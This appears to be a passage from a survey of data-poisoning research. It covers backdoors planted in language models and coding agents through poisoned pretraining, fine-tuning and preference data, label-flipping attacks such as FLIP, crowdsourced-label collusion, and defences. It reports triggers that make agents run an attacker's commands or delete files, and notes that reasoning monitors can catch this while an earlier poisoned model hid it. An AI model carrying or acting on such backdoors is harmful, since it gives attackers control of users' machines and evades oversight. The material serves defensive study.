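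In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found that it took about 50 planted examples to change models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. They added one arbitrary word to some harmful questions and gave "Sure" as the whole answer, so the training data contained no harmful answers. When new harmful questions contained the trigger word, the Llama models often wrote "Sure" and then gave a harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 usually stopped after "Sure".

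One annotator could write 50 examples in a day. But the attacker in this study writes both the question and the answer, and so has more control than an annotator who can only flip labels.

### From gibberish to commands on a user's computer

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a product, and whether more complicated behaviour takes more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, in this case by typing commands at a command line. Their attacker wants the agent to respond to the trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, a single memorised command gives the attacker lasting control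 over what happens on the victim's machine.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, the filtered web text in which Zhang and colleagues found a tarpit page. In the main experiments 0.1% of those tokens were poisoned. The models then went through three stages of clean post-training, which is everything developers do after pretraining:

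1. Fine-tuning on example conversations and command-line tasks
2. Training on pairs of better and worse answers
3. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving command-line tasks correctly

The attacker in this set-up can only add documents to the pretraining text, and does not know how the developer will train the model afterwards.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. A demonstration is a mock conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose, as though documenting routine behaviour, and might be a manual page, a forum answer or a programmer's note about a code change. The researchers had a language model write the documents. For the declarations, they combined 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and 50 styles to produce 500,000 documents that all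 teach the same rule.

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, even though a demonstration looks much more like the situation the agent will meet. In the 4-billion-parameter model, with the more effective of two triggers, declarations succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts and demonstrations on 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of replying, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while a declaration teaches it something more like a fact, which that training does not correct. Their experiments fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

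One of the two triggers is a row of ten unusual punctuation marks that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker must put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other is any file path containing the word "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's computers, and the victim's own request would then set off the backdoor. The path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

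These are the success rates for declarations at the 0.1% poison rate, after all three stages of post-training:

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Punctuation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages need some explanation. The researchers ran each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once. This suits the threat, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. It also gives much higher figures than a single try would. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each try, then

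1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, so p ≈ 0.08

An average success rate as low as 8% per try could therefore produce the 92.7% result. For the 10.5% result, the minimum is about 0.35% per try. The true averages could be higher, because some prompts probably succeed much more often than others.

The clean training did little to remove the backdoor. With the path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after the second stage and 92.7% at the end.

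### What happened at lower poison rates

Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison rate for the 4-billion-parameter model, using declarations and the punctuation trigger. The agent produced the command on 0.8% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.01% (50,000 documents) and on 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). It is very unlikely that fewer poisoned documents had a stronger effect, since the difference is about 8 prompts against 14 and each figure comes from one training run. Runs also varied widely at the 0.1% rate, where one reached 20.0% and the average of three was 10.5%.

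The effect at the lowest rate is probably real, since the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But it is weak, and the trigger may succeed as rarely as once in 2,300 tries. The researchers did not test the path trigger at the lower rates. This is the most important gap in the experiment, because that trigger was about nine times as successful at 0.1%.

The lowest dose in the 2026 experiment was 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Those documents made models of every size produce gibberish, while the 2026 dose left a backdoor that worked on about one prompt in 70. The 250-document figure therefore applies only to one simple behaviour in models that had no further training. The 2026 experiment also can't show whether the amount of planted data or its share of the training text matters for agents, because all three models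 trained on the same amount of text.

The difference matters to an outsider who plants text in web comments. At the previous section's rate, they would need about 6,300 suitable pages for 250 documents, 63,000 for 2,500, and 12.5 million for 500,000. One person with some software could manage 6,300 comments, but 12.5 million would be very hard to hide.

### How well do the 2026 results answer the sceptics?

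One common objection to the 250-document result is that gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model. Hu and colleagues answer much of this objection, because their agent learned to produce a command that does serious harm by giving an attacker control of a computer. But the command was a fixed string, and they did not show that poisoning can teach behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as inserting a different security hole into each program a coding agent edits.

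Another objection is that the models were small. The largest had 13 billion parameters in the 2025 experiments and 4 billion in the 2026 ones, while leading models are far larger and train on far more text. The available evidence suggests that larger models are no safer. The number of planted documents needed stayed flat as models and training sets grew together, and larger models were easier to backdoor when the training set was fixed, with no sign of levelling off. It is reasonable to expect that leading models are vulnerable too, but nobody has tested this. Many developers also add a stage after pretraining that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and neither team included one.

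A larger model may not help the attacker in every setting. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put backdoors directly into finished models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then trained them further as an unsuspecting developer would. Clean fine-tuning cut the backdoors' success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. The rate fell most in the largest model, but that model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is an imperfect test of size. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. These rates are for single tries, so they are not comparable with the 32-try figures above.

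Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare for the clean training by training the backdoored model a little more before release, to strengthen the backdoor and make it conflict less with ordinary fine-tuning. The success rate after both stages was then 76% instead of 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 36% instead of 8% for the 30-billion-parameter model.

The last objection is that developers filter their data. Hu and colleagues did not test in their 2026 work whether filters would remove the poison, since they added their documents to FineWeb after its filters had run. They argue that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and that declarations are hard to detect because they have no chat formatting and, with the path trigger, no strange characters. This is convincing for filters that look for such signs. But a filter might still notice thousands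 of documents that all recommend the same command from the same web address, and the researchers did not try such a filter. Removing near-duplicates would probably not be enough, because the documents differ in topic and style.

### Poisoned datasets and ready-made models

An attacker can also skip pretraining and target later stages of training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft security study, describes how poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Anyone can publish a checkpoint on a public hub.

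Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the Microsoft study, measured an attack of this type in *Kerkoporta*. Their attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned data and publishes the result as an improved coding model. When an agent running the model reads a trigger keyword, for example in a file, it deletes the user's files, leaks the commands the user types or opens the computer to remote control.

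The researchers started with about 2,400 clean records of an agent solving coding tasks and added poisoned ones. They then tested models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on tasks like those in training and on five unfamiliar code repositories:

| Poisoned records added | As a share of the clean records | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 240 | Up to 10% | Above zero in some cases | 0% |
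| 600 | 25% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 1,200 | 50% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

Each poisoned record came with a clean version of the same task, without the trigger, to teach the model to act only when the trigger was present. The poisoned records therefore made up a sixth of the whole training set in the middle row and a quarter in the last row.

This is far more than the 50 examples in Tan and colleagues' study. The difference may be partly because the agent has to notice a keyword in the middle of a long task and then issue a correctly formed command in a codebase it has never seen. Testing only on familiar tasks would be misleading, because at 600 records the backdoor worked almost perfectly on those tasks but only about half the time on others. Syros and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of planted records from the effect of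 their share of the data. They also tested the smaller amounts of planted data with only one of the three actions.

The zero in the first row is mildly reassuring for a developer who buys records from several suppliers, because one bad supplier might not provide enough planted data. It doesn't reassure someone who downloads a finished model from an attacker, because the attacker chose everything that went into it. The attack is also inexpensive, since the poisoning stage ran on a single graphics processor.

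Poisoning made the models perform worse, which might have exposed the attack. The smaller model's average score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.6%, so a user comparing scores on those tasks would have preferred the poisoned model to the original. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time on unfamiliar repositories. The larger model's score fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%.

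The backdoor also worked in other harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a computer's tools. Syros and colleagues prepared the poisoned records with Claude Code, where the attack on the smaller model succeeded 97% of the time. It succeeded 74% of the time in a harness called Pi and 37% in OpenAI's Codex, which takes commands in a different form. When they instead tied the backdoor to a tool that only Claude Code offers, it never worked in Pi.

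### Can a developer detect the backdoor?

Ordinary quality tests are a poor way to find a backdoor. At the largest size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to see anything wrong.

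A careless attacker may still damage the model enough for a developer to notice. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, inserting the backdoor reduced the 30-billion-parameter model's score on a standard software-repair test from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared the original model's score with the backdoored model's would have had good reason to reject the backdoored one.

Checking the training data for harmful content would miss Tan and colleagues' poisoned examples, because the answer in each one is just the word "Sure". A reviewer would be more likely to find them by looking for harmful questions with agreeable answers, but would first have to think of checking for that pattern.

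Someone monitoring a model's written reasoning could catch the backdoor in *Kerkoporta* as it fires. Like many recent models, the poisoned ones write out their reasoning before they act, and Syros and colleagues had trained them to mention the trigger there. Removing those mentions from the training data cut the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar repositories from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger. Syros and colleagues warn that monitoring may not keep working, because earlier work by one of them produced a poisoned model whose reasoning looked entirely innocent.

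Inspecting models for backdoors is at an early stage. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can spot a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. That attack uses no poisoned data. Training on poisoned data changes many more parameters, so the same method may not find those changes.

Hu and colleagues have more confidence in restricting what the agent can do. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run a command before it can do damage. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, allow only approved commands or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These controls matter most for the path trigger, because removing file paths from a user's request would break the task. The team did not test how many malicious commands the controls would stop, or how often they would block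 legitimate ones.

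## What can someone do who controls only the labels?

Annotators can usually change only the labels. A model can tolerate many random labelling errors, but someone who chooses the wrong labels carefully can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by changing 3% of the labels, without altering any images.

### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled example they added 100 with random labels, and the network still read more than 90% of the test digits correctly. This is possible because the correct digit can still be the most common label, by a small margin. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, about 10 of every 100 are right by chance. Out of 101 labels, 11 are then correct, and each of the nine wrong digits gets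 10.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for certain networks. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, such a network can approach the best possible accuracy with enough data, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is 90%.

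Both results depend on the errors pointing in many directions, but an attacker can make them all point the same way. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, in 2011 Biggio and colleagues compared random and deliberately chosen label flips on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The chosen flips did damage even when the training method was designed to withstand bad labels.

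### How FLIP plants a backdoor

Someone who controls only the labels can fairly easily make a classifier less accurate. They can also plant a backdoor, although this looks much harder because the trigger never appears in the training images. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) demonstrated such a backdoor using a method called FLIP. The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and a small network called ResNet-32. The trigger was a pattern of faint stripes across the whole picture, and the attacker wanted the model to classify any truck with the stripes as a deer.

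FLIP has three steps:

1. **Train expert models on backdoored data.** The attacker copies the dataset, adds striped trucks labelled "deer", and trains several models on the result. These models have the backdoor, but the attacker cannot give them to the victim and uses them only as a guide. The attacker saves each expert's parameters at many points during training.
2. **Optimise soft labels for the clean images.** A soft label spreads its weight over several classes, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. The attacker starts from a saved expert with parameters θ and takes one training step in two ways. The step on the poisoned images leads to θ′, and the step on clean images with soft labels leads to φ′. The attacker then adjusts the soft labels to reduce the distance between the two results, relative to the length of the expert's own step:

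   loss = ‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

   After many repetitions, a student model that trains on the clean images and these labels follows roughly the same path as the experts.
3. **Flip the highest-scoring labels.** A real annotator has to choose one class per image, so the attacker turns the soft labels into ordinary ones. Each image gets a score:

   score = largest value for any wrong class − value for the correct class

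The values are logits, the raw numbers that software converts into the percentages of a soft label. The attacker changes the labels of the images with the highest scores, giving each image the wrong class with the highest logit.

Suppose Sally's supplier runs this on her gears. For one photograph of a cracked gear, the optimised values are 1.0 for "cracked", 2.5 for "sound" and 0.2 for "dented". The score is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so this photograph is a good candidate for the false label "sound". A photograph of another cracked gear has values of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Its score is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0, so the supplier leaves its label alone.

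The next table compares FLIP with a simple attack that labels randomly chosen trucks "deer". Attack success is the share of striped trucks that the trained model classifies as deer.

| Labels flipped | Share of all labels | FLIP: attack success | FLIP: accuracy on clean images | Random trucks: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 92.4% | not given |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 92.3% | not given |
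| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 92.1% | not given |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 90.7% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 89.9% | 23.0% |

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 flips. The model classified 99.7% of striped trucks as deer, and its accuracy on clean images fell by about three points. The random attack needed 5,000 flips to reach 94.9%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs of trucks, so the attacker had relabelled every one, and the model no longer recognised trucks with or without stripes.

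Jha and colleagues also tried choosing trucks that happen to resemble the stripes, but this reached only 32.0% with 1,500 flips, so such resemblance does not explain FLIP's success. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of FLIP's 1,500 flips were on trucks and 1,209 carried the label "deer", so a reviewer who looked only for trucks labelled "deer" would miss several hundred.

### Who could carry it out?

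Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs just under one hour of computing on a single graphics processor. The attacker does not need to know the victim's exact model. Labels designed for ResNet-32 worked 98.0% of the time on the larger ResNet-18, though only 40.2% of the time when the victim retrained just the last layer of a large pretrained network. The choice of trigger matters more than knowing the model. With a trigger that changed only three pixels, flipping 1,500 labels worked 29.9% of the time.

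The attacker's main obstacle is limited access to the dataset. When the attacker could see 80% of the training images, flipping 1,500 labels still worked 98.5% of the time. At 40% the success rate was 74.1%, and at 20% it was 21.8%, which is no better than relabelling random trucks. An annotator who sees a fifth of the images would therefore gain little from FLIP. A labelling supplier that handles the whole dataset, or an intruder in its label store, is much better placed. If several annotators vote on each image, the attacker also has to control the vote on all 1,500 images.

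Labels may come from another model instead of people. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small student model on the answers of a larger teacher model. The teacher's labels can backdoor the student, although distillation had seemed a good way to remove backdoors. An ordinary backdoored teacher passed its backdoor on only 0.2% of the time. But a teacher can supply soft labels directly, so the attacker can skip the third step of FLIP and use the soft labels from the second. The backdoor then worked 98.7% of the time in a ResNet-18 student.

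### Checking labels against similar images

Dey and Islam studied what a developer can do about FLIP before training, with no trusted labels and no idea which classes the attacker has chosen. One natural check is to compare each image's label with those of the images most like it. Software describes every image by a list of numbers, called features, and finds the 20 images with the most similar features. The suspicion score is the share of these neighbours that have a different label:

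suspicion = neighbours with a different label / 20

If a photograph labelled "cat" has 18 neighbours labelled "dog" and 2 labelled "cat", its score is 0.9.

Dey and Islam used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well such scores work. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect check gives 1.

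They tested the check on an attack that makes a model call dogs cats. They kept the labels and the formula the same and changed only the source of the features:

- With features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, the AUROC was 0.546, barely better than guessing.
- With features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen these labels, it was 0.967. The researchers left DINOv2 frozen, meaning that they did not train it any further.
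- With features from the victim's type of network trained on the correct labels, it was 0.995. A real defender could not do this, but it shows that the network itself was not the problem.

A model trained on the poisoned labels learns to classify the mislabelled dogs as cats, so its features place them among the cats, where their false labels match their neighbours' labels. DINOv2's features still place them among the dogs.

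### What it costs to remove the backdoor

Jha and colleagues had already found that a defence called SPECTRE works against FLIP on trucks, reducing the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 1.7%. SPECTRE also uses features from a model trained on the poisoned data, but it does not compare labels. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) explains that poisoned items leave a trace in how the features vary together, and that SPECTRE uses statistics that resist outliers to make this trace stand out. In that study, SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean items on one dataset but failed on another.

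Dey and Islam measured how much good data SPECTRE throws away, and compared it with a cheaper audit of their own. Their audit averages the DINOv2 features of all the images with each label. It then recalculates each average without the 20% of images farthest from it, since these are the likeliest to have wrong labels. An image is suspicious if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own. For each defence, they deleted the suspicious images and trained a new model on the rest:

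| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

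SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the class-average audit deleted about 6% of the dataset. Including the final training run, the audit takes 1.08 times as long as training the model once and SPECTRE takes twice as long, because SPECTRE requires the developer to first train a model on the poisoned data. SPECTRE does much better if the defender knows which class the attacker is targeting, but a real defender would not know this.

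The audit left about a quarter of the attack in place on three of the four class pairs that Dey and Islam tested: dog to cat, cat to dog, and car to truck. This slightly overstates what remains for dog to cat, because a model trained on correct labels already misclassifies 6.1% of striped dogs as cats. Before running any attack, the researchers counted the photographs an attacker could relabel without the new label conflicting with those of most neighbours. All three pairs had some, including 265 dogs that could be relabelled as cats, but no trucks could be relabelled as deer. Among the three pairs, the count did not predict how much of the attack would survive, and only one pair with a count of zero went through the full test.

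For Sally, the harder pairs are probably the better guide, since a scratched gear looks much more like a sound gear than a truck looks like a deer. DINOv2 may also be less useful to her, because it learned from web images, many of them similar to CIFAR-10's. Dey and Islam warn that its neighbourhoods may not form properly in fields such as industrial inspection, though they did not test any such field.

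### A better detection score can give a worse model

Dey and Islam found that choosing an audit by its AUROC, which avoids training a new model for every candidate, can lead to the wrong choice. On the dog-to-cat attack, they compared their class-average audit with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, and let each delete 2,728 images. Confident Learning had the higher AUROC, 0.959 against 0.951, but the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after its deletions, compared with 25.7% after those of the class-average audit.

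AUROC measures the ranking of all 50,000 images, while a defender deletes only those near the top. A method can rank most unflipped labels correctly and still mix many of them with the flipped ones at the top of the list. AUPRC, which gives more weight to the top, ranked the two methods correctly (0.353 against 0.727). But it sometimes gave a higher score to the slightly worse of two similar audits, so the safest test is to retrain the model and try the attack on it, at least in a rehearsal where the developer knows the trigger.

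The ranking also changed when the attacker knew about the audit. Dey and Islam gave the attacker the defender's scoring software and let it choose flips that would avoid suspicion. The class-average audit, which had been the best, caught only 1.4% of them. The cruder neighbour check caught 58.5% of the same flips. It is hard to evade because many neighbours have to agree. With the same allowance for suspicion, the attacker found 579 flips that would pass the class-average audit and only 5 for the neighbour check.

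However, flips chosen to evade the audit are also less effective. After the defender had deleted 5% of the data, the evasive attack succeeded 24.2% of the time, almost the same as the 24.3% for an attacker who ignored the audit. Switching to the neighbour check caught 45.0% of the flips instead of 28.4%, but lowered the success rate by only about two points, too little to distinguish from chance. This attacker only chose which labels to flip, and one who also trained new experts with the audit in mind might do better. All of these results come from one dataset, one type of network and one trigger, and the researchers tested only deletion. Correcting suspicious labels or giving them less weight might work better.

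### When the label is a choice between two replies

Chatbot developers ask annotators to choose the better of two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the annotators' choices.

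*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is an early study of a dishonest annotator in this process. The annotator writes prompts as well as labels, which was normal in the dataset used. The annotator adds a secret word to some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful reply as the better one, aiming to produce a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the secret word.

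Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The model preferred the harmless reply in only 42.5% of test pairs that contained the secret word, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so measuring that accuracy would not reveal the attack. Searching the data for harmful prompts would also reveal little, because datasets of this kind are supposed to contain them.

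Corrupting the chatbot itself took about 5% of the conversations, or roughly 2,100, for models with both 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reward model only scores what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot must produce harmful replies during training before it can be rewarded for them. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed the developer did not check the labels and used the same prompts in both stages, which makes the attack easier.

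A similar gap appears with DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. Two models trained on them ranked the attacker's reply higher in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts they wrote the kind of reply the attacker wanted only 30% and 7% of the time. DPO trains a model to rank one reply above another, and the higher-ranked reply can still be unlikely.

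### How many preference labels does an attacker need?

*GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors in human feedback, reports that earlier attacks needed to poison as little as 1–5% of the data. Many of those attackers could write prompts or replies, but Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied an annotator who can only choose between the replies on the screen. They started with an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a chatbot long-winded. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, this attack made the replies of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model 163% longer on average.

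Kusaka and colleagues then looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. A reward model represents each reply with a few thousand features, so in a large dataset many different sets of flips push the model in nearly the same direction, and the attacker can pick the smallest. This saved 20–30% of the flips on the dataset of 160,800 comparisons, 8–13% on one of about 74,000, and none on one of 3,820. On the largest dataset, using fewer flips also weakened the attack. The Llama model's replies were 127% longer instead of 163%, and the effect on the smaller Phi model fell by half. Even the reduced attack needed more than 5,000 flips on that dataset, which is a lot for one annotator.

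Theory suggests that the number of flips should grow with the dataset when the attacker wants to change a model's general behaviour. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO for a simplified model whose preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features. Training stops changing such a model when the pushes from all the comparisons cancel out. If an attacker wants it to stop at a particular set of parameters, the flips have to cancel the push g that the honest labels would exert there. Each flip contributes at most 2β, where β is a setting that controls how far DPO lets the model move from its starting point. This gives a minimum:

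number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

If g has length 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. Because g is the sum of the pushes from every comparison, doubling the number of similar comparisons roughly doubles both the length of g and the minimum number of flips. This scaling may not apply to backdoors, since honest data rarely contains the trigger. That would fit the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found.

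Experiments with preference labels have not settled whether the rate of poisoned examples matters more than their count. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the rate matters more, because the attack worked less well after two passes of training on data with 3% poison than after one pass on data with 5%. This is weak evidence, because a second pass repeats the same poisoned examples instead of adding new ones.

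### Ratings from ordinary users

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers may use the ratings for training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what one dishonest user could do with these buttons. The user cannot write the chatbot's replies, but can word a prompt so that the chatbot sometimes produces a false statement, then approve the statement whenever it appears. To simulate this, the researchers mixed such ratings with ordinary feedback and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined data.

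With 200 dishonest ratings out of 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 dishonest ratings and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack.

Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model gave its normal answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were dishonest. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were dishonest, it gave a false answer 16% of the time. Insecure programming was easier to teach. After 200 dishonest ratings, 60% of the model's answers to open programming tasks left out a standard security check, perhaps because the model could already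 write code that way and needed little further training to do so.

These results come from a training method called KTO, which uses single ratings instead of pairs. With DPO, the attack on the invented animal had an effect of only 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open ones. The gap between 65% and 11% is large, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable. A developer who collects user ratings would therefore have some reason to prefer DPO.

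Developers can also limit the influence of any single preference label. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing, or giving less weight to, the K comparisons that would affect training most if an attacker flipped their labels. In the paper's simplified model, the effect of a flip depends only on how different the two replies are, so a developer can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are false. The developer has to guess K, and removal discards some of the most informative honest comparisons along with any false ones. Removal helps most when the attacker has concentrated on the high-impact pairs. The mathematical guarantees apply only to the simplified model, and the tests beyond it used small networks, so it is unclear how well the method would protect a full-sized chatbot.

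## Can a labelling workforce be checked well enough to keep bad labels out?

Developers and labelling suppliers have four standard ways to check annotators. They can collect several labels for each item and take the majority answer, estimate each annotator's accuracy and weight their answers by it, mix in gold questions (items with known answers), or hire only people with good records. These checks work well against careless annotators, but much less well against someone who labels honestly most of the time and lies about a few chosen items, as an attacker using a method like FLIP would.

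### Majority voting

Suppose five inspectors judge whether each of Sally's gears is sound or cracked, and each is wrong about 10% of gears. If their mistakes are independent, so that one inspector's error makes another's no more likely, the chance that at least three of the five are wrong is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.9%

Now suppose some of the inspectors have agreed on a wrong answer, while the others still make independent mistakes 10% of the time:

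| Inspectors per gear | Colluders among them | Honest mistakes needed for a wrong result | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 2.6% |

These figures are for two possible labels. With more labels, an honest mistake may not match the colluders' answer, so two colluders would succeed less often. Honest mistakes are also rarely independent, because a faint crack, for example, is hard for everyone to see.

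Colluders benefit most if they can label the same gears. Suppose they make up 10% of a large workforce and always lie, while honest annotators err 10% of the time. If gears are assigned at random, each vote is wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and a majority vote of five annotators is wrong for about 5% of gears. Random assignment is therefore a useful defence, but many platforms let annotators choose their own items.

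### Estimating each annotator's accuracy

Majority voting counts a careless inspector's answer as much as a careful one's. The Dawid-Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, instead estimates the annotators' error rates and the true labels together. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, describe the version for two labels. Each annotator has two unknown accuracies: α, the chance of labelling a cracked gear "cracked", and β, the chance of labelling a sound gear "sound". Software alternates between two steps:

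1. **Estimate the labels.** Given the current accuracies, the software calculates the probability that each gear is cracked. If p is the overall share of cracked gears, A is the probability of getting these particular answers for a cracked gear, and B is the same probability for a sound gear, then

   P(cracked) = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

2. **Estimate the accuracies.** An annotator's α becomes the share of cracked gears that the annotator labelled "cracked", with each gear counted in proportion to its probability of being cracked. The software calculates β the same way from the sound gears, and updates p.

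The software repeats these steps until the numbers settle, then labels a gear "cracked" if its probability is above one half.

Suppose half of all gears are cracked. Three inspectors who are right 60% of the time call a gear sound, and two who are right 95% of the time call it cracked. The probability of these votes is A = 0.4³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.058 if the gear is cracked and B = 0.6³ × 0.05² ≈ 0.00054 if it is sound, so the probability that it is cracked is A / (A + B) ≈ 99%. A majority vote would call it sound. This calculation assumes that the inspectors' errors are independent given the gear's true condition.

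The same weighting can help a patient attacker. Suppose two colluders deliberately mislabel 2% of gears and label the rest correctly, so the software rates them 98% accurate. They call a cracked gear sound, while three honest inspectors, each rated 90% accurate, call it cracked. Then A (cracked) = 0.9³ × 0.02² ≈ 0.00029 and B (sound) = 0.1³ × 0.98² ≈ 0.00096, so the software labels the gear "sound" with 77% confidence, whereas a majority vote would have correctly labelled it "cracked".

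### How much can a few disguised annotators change?

Miao and colleagues designed an attack on this weakness. Their malicious workers agree with honest workers about items whose final labels they have little chance of changing, which raises their estimated accuracy, and lie about the rest. The researchers added simulated malicious workers to real crowdsourced datasets, including one in which 64 people had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. Two malicious workers who gave 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the final labels, although they supplied less than 3% of the answers. When malicious workers made up 27% of the workforce, they changed nearly half of the final labels.

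The attack did far less damage to a dataset of 1,000 tweets, changing at most about 2% of the labels. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, while each photograph had about eight, which probably explains much of the difference. In both cases the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest label, so these are worst-case results.

*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) also points out that some of the changed labels in these figures were wrong to begin with, so the attacker may have corrected them. The paper compares eight aggregation methods by the share of labels that were correct, using simpler attacks that need no knowledge of other people's answers.

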